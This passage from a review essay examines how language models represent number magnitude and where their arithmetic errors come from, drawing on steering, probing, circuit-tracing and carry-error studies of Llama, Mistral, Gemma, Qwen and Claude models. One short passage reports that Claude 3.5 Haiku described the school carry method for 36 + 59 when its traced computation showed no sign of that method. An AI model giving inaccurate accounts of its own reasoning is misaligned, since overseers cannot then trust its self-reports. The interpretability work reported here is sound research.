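| 25 to 30 | 6455, the correct answer |

Any larger number counted as a success, so 6456 would have counted as much as 12515. The result shows control over the direction of the change but not over the value. Setting α to −2 lowered the answers, with a similar pattern across layers, so it is unlikely that the steering worked only by disrupting the model.

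The steering may also have worked partly by making answers longer. The steered answer, 12515, has one more digit than 6455, and an extra digit always makes the number larger. The probes' direction could largely represent length, because length accounts for almost all the variation in the data used to fit them. Counting only the steered answers that kept their original length would show how much the direction does besides changing length.

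Zhu and colleagues could not set the model's answer to a specific new number. They added a vector chosen to move the probe's reading from the model's answer to that number, but the model still gave its original answer. They suggest that adding a vector moves the hidden state out of the region it normally occupies, and that a rotation might work better. Another possible reason is that a direction that works for reading a number may not work for changing it.

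These experiments steered the model's representation of the answer, not of the numbers being added. They are evidence that the size of the answer, as represented in the middle layers, affects what the model writes, but they don't show that the model reached that answer by adding two magnitudes.

### Flipping a single digit

Levy and Geva tried to edit one digit of the input number in the model's activations. They used the two directions of a circular probe, which reads a digit as an angle, to move the digit to the opposite side of its circle. This should change the digit by 5, so flipping the tens digit of 375 should give 325. They made the edit at layer 3 of Llama 3 8B, in prompts such as "375 + 0 =", for every number from 0 to 999.

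A result counted as close if it differed from the intended number by less than the edited digit's place value. Taken literally, this allows only exact answers for the units digit, so the reported figures must also include errors of exactly one. On that reading, the last column gives the approximate chance that a random number from 0 to 999 would count as close.

| Digit flipped | Exact | Close | Close by chance |
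|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% | 19% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| Units | 15% | 50% | 0.3% |

The three rates of close results are similar, but the units-digit rate is much stronger evidence. Half of the units-digit edits landed within 1 of the intended number, which would almost never happen by chance. For the hundreds digit, a close result can be off by as much as 100.

For comparison, Levy and Geva adapted the linear method of Zhu and colleagues to aim at a specific number. It produced that number less than 1% of the time. This suggests that the digit circles influence the output more than the magnitude line does, but requiring an exact match favours the circles, because a magnitude edit could move the number to roughly the right size and still fail. A fairer measure would be the share of linear edits that landed within, say, 5% of the target.

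The digit edits were also much larger than a natural change of digit. Levy and Geva removed the original digit's component from the hidden state, then added it back reversed and scaled up by a factor of 19. This was the largest factor they found at which the model still wrote a number. They reasoned that the model may hold several representations of a number and that scaling one up would give it more weight. If the model relied on the digit circles alone, an edit of normal size should have been enough.

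Adding 0 is also closer to copying than to arithmetic. The edits show that digit circles can affect which number the model repeats, but the same experiment on questions such as 375 + 248 would better test whether the model uses them to add.

### Steering facts the model recalls

When a model recalls a birth year, the prompt contains no digits for it to copy. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, steered recalled quantities in Llama 2 and other models. They used partial least squares to find directions in the hidden state at the last token of a name that predict the number the model gives for that person or place. They fitted these directions on 1,000 well-known people or places for each property and tested the steering on 100 others.

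They made each edit in 80 steps, from a strong push one way to a strong push the other. The edit covered five layers, centred about 30% of the way through the model, and up to four tokens around the end of the name. Llama 2 13B normally says, correctly, that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. Its answers changed as follows:

| Strength of the edit | Birth year, fifth direction | Birth year, first direction |
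|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 | 1815 |
| −0.5 | 1882 | 1619 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1929 | 1902 |
| 0.5 | 1964 | 1932 |
| 1.0 | 2012 | 1941 |

A good direction for reading a quantity may not be the best one for changing it. The first direction is most closely related to birth year, but editing along the fifth changed the stated year more steadily. The rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the stated year was 0.98 for the fifth direction and 0.91 for the first.

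The answers moved in jumps, with long stretches where they didn't change. When Heinzerling and Inui steered the model's activations for the population of Zittau, a German town, its answer rose from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion. The last two figures match the populations of China and the world, so the model may have produced large numbers that are common in its training text. The rank correlation for Zittau was still 0.98, because a rank correlation measures only whether larger edits go with larger answers and doesn't penalise such jumps.

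Across the test set for Llama 2 13B, the rank correlation was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.55 for longitude. The edits also changed answers about other properties. Steering along a birth-year direction shifted death years with a correlation of 0.68, which is partly reasonable, since people born later tend to die later. But side effects were common across properties:

| Model | Average correlation for the intended property | Average correlation for other properties |
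|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

In the smaller model, a direction for the wrong property worked almost as well as one for the right property. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that properties in this model share a general scale from small to large, which the model turns into a year or a population depending on the question. The larger model may have more specific directions as well. In both cases, the experiment shows that a graded quantity can influence a recalled number, but not that the model would use such a quantity to add numbers in a prompt.

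### Early and late layers

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* used steering to test whether magnitude affects comparisons. Cacioli fitted a probe for log-magnitude at several layers and added its direction to the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 200 comparison questions. Cacioli then compared the change in the probability of the model's choice with the average change from ten random directions.

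The planned version of this experiment found no clear effect. It used numbers in ordinary digits, which Llama and Mistral compared with 97.6% and 99.4% accuracy, and Cacioli argues that this left little room for steering to make a difference. An exploratory version used harder questions, such as whether "three dozen" is more than "twenty-eight":

| Model | Effect relative to random directions, earlier layer | Effect relative to random directions, later layer |
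|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.07 times (layer 5) | 1.22 times (layer 23) |
| Mistral 7B | 2.85 times (layer 13) | 2.29 times (layer 22) |

In Llama, steering had a much more specific effect at layer 5 than at layer 23, even though the distances between numbers fit a logarithmic scale better at layer 23. Cacioli concludes that the layers that represent magnitude in the most orderly way are not the ones the model uses to compare numbers. The evidence from Mistral is less clear, because steering at its later layer still had more than twice the effect of steering along random directions.

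The effects were small. At layer 5 in Llama, steering shifted the probability by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The paper's table and text give different sizes for the shift at layer 23, so the ratios are safer for comparing the layers. The test also used only ten random directions, so a direction no different from them would have had a 1 in 11 chance of beating all ten. The probe's direction is only one of many that fit its 26 numbers, and another might have given different results.

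Timing may also explain the difference between layers. In the patching experiments on Mistral 7B, changes to the number tokens stopped affecting the answer after layer 20, apparently because the last token already contained the necessary information. If Llama works in a similar way, changing a number's token at layer 23 would be too late to affect the answer, however well that layer represents magnitude.

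### Two paths for 36 + 59

A model could calculate by combining a rough magnitude with exact digits. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers had access to the model's activations because they work at Anthropic.

Their method, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* introduces, replaces the model's MLPs with a simpler approximation. The approximation consists of 30 million features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable pattern, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers then trace which features influence one another and the answer. For 36 + 59, they found two main paths:

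- On the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

Together, these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The approximate path can be off by almost 5 in either direction without changing the result.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested the last-digit path on an academic citation. The features for adding 6 and 9 were also active when the model predicted the citation's year. The journal's volume number was 36, and adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers swapped these features for the ones that add 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, so only the last digit changed, to the correct value for 9 + 9.

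That swap gives no direct evidence about the approximate path. The tracing also relies on an approximation of the model and does not explain how the model's attention patterns are formed. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. The two paths are therefore a well-supported account of how one model does some additions, but may not describe how models add in general.

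When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. They found no sign of this method when they traced the model's computation, so a model's explanation of its own arithmetic is poor evidence of whether it uses magnitudes.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a related account of addition in three open models. In their account, the model represents each number as a helix, made up of a magnitude line and circles, and adds two numbers by combining their helices.

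### What the experiments support together

The steering results are strong evidence that magnitude can affect a model's output. Pushing activations along a magnitude direction changed the sums Mistral 7B produced, the years Llama 2 recalled and, slightly, the comparisons Llama 3 8B made. However, these experiments show only that magnitude can influence the output when researchers intervene on it, not that the model needs it.

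To test whether the model needs the magnitude, researchers have to remove it. The closest experiment is by Zhou and colleagues, who removed low-frequency waves from the MLPs of a fine-tuned GPT-2-XL. The model's answers then usually had the right units digit but the wrong overall size. This fits the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the models are very different.

The evidence is weaker that a model adds two magnitudes and outputs the result. In Mistral 7B, the answer followed the patched digit, not the larger value readable in the same state. Attempts to set a specific number by moving along a magnitude line also failed in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Most plausibly, models use rough size alongside more exact information about digits or remainders, and the balance depends on the model and the task.

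A more direct test would remove the magnitude direction from the hidden states of the numbers being added, while leaving their digit circles intact. If the model uses both, its answers should keep the right last digit but become less accurate in overall size. If the answers stay correct, the model either doesn't need that direction or can recover the size from the digits.

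## Checking whether coarse magnitude explains arithmetic errors

If a model calculates with a coarse magnitude, its wrong answers should fall in a recognisable pattern around the right ones. Researchers can compare this pattern with the model's actual errors and with the patterns that other causes would produce.

### What each account predicts

Levy and Geva's sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833 shows how the predictions differ:

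| Account | What goes wrong | Likely wrong answers for 833 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on a magnitude line | The model adds slightly inaccurate values | 829, 831, 836 |
| Digit fault | The model gets one digit wrong, in any place | 633, 838, 873 |
| Coarse size with an exact last digit | The size is off by more than 5 | 823, 843 |
| Carry error | The model carries one too few or one too many | 823, 733 |

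The third account is the two-path calculation that Lindsey and colleagues described in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If this account is correct, the last digit of a wrong answer is still right, so every error is a multiple of 10, and small multiples are the most common.

In the fourth account, the error depends on which carry fails. The units digits add up to 23, so the tens column should receive a carry of 2. Carrying only 1 gives 823. With the correct carry, the tens column adds up to 13, and losing the carry from that column gives 733.

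An answer of 823 fits three of the four accounts, so it is weak evidence for any of them. An answer of 633 points to a digit fault, because it is far from 833 in size and no single off-by-one carry can produce it.

### How often a coarse magnitude would be right

The best probe for Mistral 7B had a median error of 2.3% on synthetic questions. Suppose a model's answer to the sum above were that coarse, with errors on a bell curve:

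1. An error of 2.3% on 833 is about 19, so half of the answers would be off by more than 19.
2. On a bell curve, the median error is 0.674 standard deviations, so the standard deviation would be about 28.4.
3. The answer would round to exactly 833 only if the error were below 0.5. The chance of this is about 1/(28.4 × √(2π)), or 1.4%.

Real models do far better on short sums. When Kadlčík and colleagues had Llama 3 8B add two numbers below 500, it got only 0.24% of the sums wrong. To match that rate at 833 using magnitude alone, a model would need an estimate with a median error of about 0.013%, making it roughly 170 times more precise than the probe's reading.

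The 2.3% describes how well a probe reads a number in Mistral 7B's prompt, while the 0.24% describes the sums that Llama 3 8B writes. The probe may also be less precise than the hidden state it reads. The calculation therefore rules out a model that adds values as coarse as the probe's readings, but it doesn't show how coarse the model's own representation of magnitude is.

A coarse magnitude could still be part of an accurate method if the model combined it with exact digits. With the same 2.3% error, the chance of getting 833 right would be:

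| Exact information besides the size | Largest error in size that leaves the answer right | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 1.4% |
| last digit | 5 | 14% |
| last two digits | 50 | 92% |

An exact last digit is not enough at this level of noise. If the last two digits were exact, the model would be right most of the time, and all its errors would be multiples of 100. A median error of 1.3% in the magnitude estimate would then match Llama 3 8B's error rate. Coarse magnitude could therefore still cause errors, but only those that leave some of the final digits correct.

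### Wrong answers in sums of several numbers

Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000. Most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and it was often not the units digit.

This rules out plain noise on a magnitude line as the explanation. If the correct answer is 833 and the noise is the 2.3% error above, only about 9% of wrong answers would be off by a multiple of 10, and only about 20% would have a single wrong digit. Smaller noise doesn't fit either. Llama 3 8B gets about half of its seven-number sums right, and if the noise were small enough to allow that, nine-tenths of the wrong answers would be off by exactly 1. Most wrong answers would then have a single wrong digit, as observed, but it would nearly always be the units digit.

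The results don't rule out a coarse estimate of size combined with exact final digits. Adding or subtracting 10 changes only the tens digit nine times out of ten, so this explanation also predicts mostly single-digit errors. Its simplest version doesn't easily explain errors that are multiples of 100. If the last digit were always exact and the model were right half the time, about 91% of its errors would be 10 in either direction, and almost none would be 100. Errors of 100 would need a second cause, such as a size estimate that is occasionally off by more than 50 when the last two digits are exact.

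The relative frequency of errors of 10, 20, 30 and so on would help distinguish the remaining explanations. If the errors come from a coarse estimate of size, their frequency should fall steeply after 10. If the model misread a tens digit in one of the inputs, larger errors such as 40 or 50 should also be common. Carry errors should mostly be 10 or 100, although a sum of seven numbers can carry as much as 6, so larger errors are possible.

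Levy and Geva saw a similar pattern in GPT-4o, where most errors were multiples of 10. They had to use longer sums to get enough errors to study. The sums had 20 numbers according to the paper's main text and 15 according to its appendix. When they used numbers with more digits instead of longer sums, errors that were multiples of 100 and 1,000 also appeared.

Gemma 2 2B, which writes one digit at a time, makes a different kind of error. Sun and colleagues tested it on 319,972 sums of two numbers with totals below 1,000, and it got 3,329 of them (about 1%) wrong. They counted how often each digit was wrong:

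| Digit of the answer | Wrong answers with this digit wrong | Share of all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 3,328 | almost 100% |
| Tens | 2,203 | 66% |
| Units | 537 | 16% |

Small errors from a noisy magnitude would nearly always change the units digit and rarely change the hundreds digit. But at least 84% of this model's errors are multiples of 10, as in Llama 3 8B, so they leave the units digit correct. The average wrong answer has 1.8 wrong digits, so the finding that most errors affect one digit doesn't hold for this model. Carry errors can explain why the hundreds and tens digits are so often wrong together.

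### Carries from digits the model hasn't reached

People add from right to left, so they know every carry before they need it, but a model writes its answer from left to right and must account for carries from columns it hasn't written yet. In 246 + 155 = 401, the first digit is 4 only because the units column carries into the tens column, which then carries into the hundreds.

*The Lookahead Limitation* proposes that models look only one column ahead. If the digits in the next column add up to 8 or less, no carry can come from it, and if they add up to 10 or more, a carry is certain. If they add up to 9, everything depends on the column after that, and the model has to guess. The paper tested this on five kinds of sum, with 100 questions of each kind and no worked examples:

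| Kind of sum | Example | Sum of the tens digits | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 5 | 99% | 100% |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 | 5 | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens only | 252 + 163 | 11 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units through the tens | 246 + 155 | 9 | 77% | 94% |
| No carry, but tens digits add up to 9 | 256 + 142 | 9 | 71% | 80% |

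Both models are almost perfect until the tens digits add up to 9. All five examples have answers between 355 and 415, so the answer's coarse magnitude would not explain why only the last two kinds are hard.

The one-digit lookahead limit is less strict than the paper suggests. When the next column sums to 9, a model with that limit has to guess whether there is a carry, so it would get the first digit right half the time. Both models did better than that. The paper calculates that one-digit lookahead allows at most 97.4% accuracy on the first digit of two-number sums, but this treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 comes up 10% of the time, which lowers the expected accuracy to 95%. Gemma 2 9B reached 98.8%, so it must have some information from digits further right.

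Adding more numbers makes the problem worse because the carries can be larger. With random digits, 10% of column sums are ambiguous for two numbers, and this share rises by 10 percentage points for each additional number. The first-digit accuracy of Mistral and Gemma falls roughly as this predicts, and falls further for sums of eight to ten numbers.

Causal evidence also supports the one-digit lookahead. The researchers took neurons in Gemma 2 9B that earlier work had linked to the tens digit, and replaced their activity on 347 + 231 with their activity on 347 + 482, where the tens column carries. Across 200 such pairs, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by an average of 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of a hundreds digit one higher rose by 48.8. The neurons for one digit therefore help determine the carry into the digit to its left.

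This account applies less directly to Levy and Geva's sums, because Llama 3 8B writes the three-digit answer as a single token. With six-digit numbers, which take two tokens, the same weakness appeared at the boundary between the tokens. The accuracy of the thousands digit dropped sharply for sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where a carry has to pass through the hundreds column to reach the thousands. Llama 3 70B had the same problem.

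Carry errors can look like near misses in value. When Mistral and Gemma get 246 + 155 wrong, they often write 391, which is only 10 away from the correct answer, 401. *The Lookahead Limitation* suggests that after a wrong first digit, the model chooses the remaining digits to stay close to the correct value, since it writes 391 rather than 301. A simpler explanation is that the model adds each column but ignores the carry from the units, which also gives 391. Dropping that carry would also make the hundreds and tens digits wrong together, as they are in two-thirds of Gemma 2 2B's errors.

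The paper's other example is better evidence that size plays a role. For 256 + 142 = 398, the models tend to write 400. An unnecessary carry would give 408, so it doesn't explain the final 0. The model may be using an estimate of the total's size, or it may tend to produce round numbers after writing 40. The paper bases this observation on reading through the errors and doesn't count how often it happens.

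### A rough magnitude that decides the carry

The carry account doesn't entirely replace the magnitude account, because a model could work out the carry from a rough magnitude. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, does this. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and studied the hidden states from which it writes each digit of the answer.

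They define the carry potential of a column as the total of everything to its right, measured in units of that column:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ is the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. For the hundreds column of 246 + 155, r₁ = 9 and r₂ = 11, so Φ is 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01 and the carry is 1.

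Wen and colleagues suggest that the model estimates the carry potential Φ with some noise and then rounds down. If the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number, the model gets the carry wrong and usually writes a digit that is off by one. In the examples of the five kinds of sum tested earlier, Φ is 0.55, 0.61 and 1.15 for the three easy ones and 1.01 and 0.98 for the two hard ones. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, the model would misjudge the carry about 31% of the time at 1.01 and 16% at 0.98, but almost never in the easy examples.

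In Qwen3-4B, errors were concentrated where Φ was close to a whole number and were rare in between. When Wen and colleagues reduced the last layer's hidden states to two dimensions, the states for sums with the same column total also lay roughly in order of Φ. This second result is harder to interpret because the model's next-digit prediction comes from the last layer. A state between the regions for 1 and 2 may only reflect that the model assigns substantial probability to both digits, which would happen near a boundary even if the model never calculated Φ.

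One-digit lookahead and a noisy carry potential predict errors in nearly the same places. Their predictions differ when the next column adds up to exactly 10. In 250 + 151 = 401, the tens digits guarantee a carry, so a model that looks one column ahead should get the carry right. But Φ is 1.01, the same as for 246 + 155, so a model using a noisy estimate of Φ would make errors equally often on both sums. Comparing error rates on many such pairs would be a simple way to test the two accounts.

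If the carry potential account is right, a coarse magnitude does cause arithmetic errors, but most probing studies measure a different magnitude, the size of an entire number in the prompt. The carry potential is the size of a column's remainder, and a slight error in it changes that column's digit by one, whatever the column's place value. In a ten-digit answer, the error is 100 if this happens in the hundreds column and a billion if it happens in the billions column.

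### Long additions and multiplications

Commercial models make similar carry errors. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested several of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (leading models in 2025, since replaced by newer ones). They asked each model to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Without code to do the calculation, every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer.

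Bie and colleagues looked at the first wrong digit in each answer. They classed an error as a close carry if that digit was off by one and the column to its right, including any carry into it, added up to 9 or 10. They classed an error as a misalignment if the answer began as though the model had shifted one of the numbers sideways. For example, shifting the first number in 555,555 + 123,456 by one place gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006, so an answer beginning 567900 would count. Together, the two types accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Claude's errors were mostly close carries, and the other two models' errors were mostly misalignments.

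A coarse magnitude of the whole answer can't explain the close carry errors. In a 40-digit sum, a magnitude accurate to 2.3% determines roughly the first two digits, so it could neither cause nor prevent a mistake in the fifteenth. The errors fit a pattern in which each close carry has the same small, independent chance of going wrong. A random 40-digit sum contains about eight close carries, so a language model that misjudged 2% of them would get about 85% of such sums right.

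Noise near a threshold would produce these errors, but they don't establish whether the cause is a noisy carry potential or limited lookahead. A column can total 10 because its digits add up to 10, or because they add up to 9 and a carry comes in from the right. Only the second case is hard for a model with only one column of lookahead. The team could make the comparison proposed above by counting errors separately for the two cases in the answers it already has.

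Misalignment errors seem to come from tokenization. GPT-5's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits, and the model was more accurate when a number's length was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini models usually shifted it by one. These errors affect the leading digits, so a rough estimate of the answer's size would often reveal them. Their frequency suggests that the models either had no such estimate for very long numbers or made little use of it.

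Multiplication errors show a different pattern. *Close enough?* (2026) examined products of short numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, where carries can be much larger than in addition. For two two-digit numbers, the carry potential can reach 17. Accuracy generally fell as carrying increased. In one column, wrong digits were 12.7 times more likely to be an even distance from the correct digit than an odd distance, so they were not simply off by one. If wrong digits were random, even distances would be slightly less common than odd ones. The model therefore often got that digit's parity right even when the digit was wrong. This would be expected if the model represented the digit partly as a wave of period 2, whereas a noisy magnitude would not produce it.

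### Numbers that the model encodes badly

A model might also make mistakes because it encodes certain numbers badly from the start. Kadlčík and colleagues tested this by checking how many wrong answers involved an input number that their sinusoidal probe could not read correctly from its embedding:

| Model | Additions wrong | Of these, with a misread input | Subtractions wrong | Of these, with a misread input |
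|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.2% | 39% | 28.1% | 9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.1% | 21% | 0.4% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.2% | 41% | 0.2% | 27% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.6% | 5% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.5% | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 8% | 0.01% | 0% |

These shares mean little unless we know how often misread numbers appear across all the questions. If the probe misread 5% of a model's numbers, about 10% of all pairs would contain a misread number by chance.

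We can work out the comparison for Llama 3 1B because the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The additions used inputs from 1 to 499, so only 4 matters there. It appears in about 0.4% of possible pairs but in 4.6% of the errors. If the team tested every pair, the model got roughly 30% of additions with 4 as an input wrong, compared with 2.5% of the others. In subtraction, 4, 977 and 999 appear in about 0.6% of possible pairs and in only 0.4% of the errors, so the model doesn't always do badly on numbers that the probe misreads.

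The team then adjusted the embeddings of the four misread numbers until the probe could read them. In additions where one of these numbers was an input or the answer, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. In multiplications, it fell from 8.5% to 7.7%. This is causal evidence that poor encoding contributes to errors, although it covers only four numbers in one small model. After the adjustment, the error rate for these additions was still about five times the model's overall rate for addition, so something else causes most of the difficulty with these numbers. Adjusting the embeddings of numbers that the probe already reads correctly would be a useful control.

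The experiment provides little evidence about coarse magnitude, because the repair restored the wave pattern that identifies an exact number and didn't specifically make the number's size more precise. OLMo 2 32B adds accurately without a regular wave pattern in its embeddings, so that pattern isn't essential either.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* makes the stronger claim that how closely the hidden states follow the wave pattern determines whether the model's answer is right. One piece of evidence is that sinusoidal probes recover the correct result more often when Llama 3.2 3B answers correctly than when it doesn't. But when the model is about to write a wrong number, its hidden states may represent that number in a perfectly regular pattern, and the probe would still count as failing because it didn't recover the correct result.

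The paper also steered hidden states on questions that the models had answered wrongly. For each possible answer y, the researchers built a vector e that their probe reads as y. They then mixed it into the hidden state h:

h′ = αh + (1 − α)e

Steering with the best α for each layer corrected up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division. However, choosing e required knowing the correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that a model can write the right number when someone inserts a wave pattern for it, but not that imprecise patterns caused the original errors. A stricter test would make the existing pattern more regular without supplying the answer.

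### Weak heuristics

Some models may do arithmetic by combining many small rules, none of which gives the answer alone. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced arithmetic in Llama 3 8B to about 200 neurons in each of its middle and late layers. For 226 − 68 = 158, for example, one neuron responds because it detects subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and another might respond because the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the model writes the answer with the highest total.

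This mechanism includes a coarse magnitude, since neurons that respond to a range of results narrow down the answer's size. It could fail because too few rules apply to a question, or because the rules raise the correct answer's score too little. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 questions the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower on the wrong ones, which supports the second.

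A low score for the correct answer does little more than describe the error, though, because a model that answers wrongly has by definition given another number a higher score. To find out whether magnitude caused the error, researchers would have to see which rules failed. If the range neurons failed, the wrong answers should have the correct last digit but fall in a different range. If the neurons for remainders failed, the answers should be roughly the right size but have the wrong last digit. Researchers could test these predictions directly by switching off each type of neuron separately and recording the wrong answers.

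Kadlčík and colleagues found a similar difference of degree in two models with about one billion parameters. The same attention heads were active whether the answer was right or wrong, but the models gave their wrong answers lower probabilities than their correct ones. This fits a calculation in which a wrong answer scores slightly higher than the correct one, and doesn't suggest that the models switch methods when they fail.

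### Right answers that the model doesn't write

Some errors may arise after the model has worked out the right answer. When Llama 3.2 3B answered incorrectly, sinusoidal probes could read the correct answer from at least one layer in 57% of subtractions, 26% of multiplications and 94% of divisions, according to *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. Counting a success at any layer gives the probes many chances to find the correct answer. The model got only 5.9% of the divisions right, so many of its division errors may come from how it responded to the prompt rather than how it calculated.

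The paper reports that some layers seem to undo correct results from earlier ones. Removing one of the three suspected layers, an early one, raised the model's multiplication accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%, but removing either of the other two did not help. In division, removing any one of the three reduced errors by 27% to 64%.

Sun and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on addition. Their probes read the correct first digit more than 90% of the time, even though Gemma 2 2B got about half of the sums wrong. The probes must therefore have been right on at least 80% of the sums that the model got wrong. They also predicted whether the model would make a mistake, with over 90% accuracy, by comparing a probe for the correct digit with a probe for the digit the model would write.

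If the hidden state contains the correct first digit, the model still has the information it needed, which would be hard to reconcile with errors caused by a coarse magnitude or a noisy carry potential. If noise pushes an estimate of the carry potential from 0.98 to 1.02, a probe that reads only this estimate can't recover the correct carry of 0. The correct digit would have to come from other information in the same state.

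The way the team chose the sums may exaggerate how much the model gets right internally. Gemma 2 2B is wrong on only about 1% of these additions, and the tens digits add up to 9 in about 10% of them. Suppose all its errors occur in those ambiguous cases. The model would then be right on about nine-tenths of the ambiguous sums in the full set, but wrong on about nine-tenths of them in a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On that second set, a probe could reach about 95% accuracy without reading the correct carry, by detecting when the model's probability was split between two digits and choosing the less likely one.

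Sun and colleagues favour the cautious reading that their probes refine partial, noisy information about the result. A better test would use only sums whose tens digits add to 9, and would keep the natural proportions of right and wrong answers. If a probe could still find the correct digit when the model fails, the error would come from how the model turns its hidden state into an answer. If the probe did no better than the model, noise or limited lookahead would be the more likely cause.
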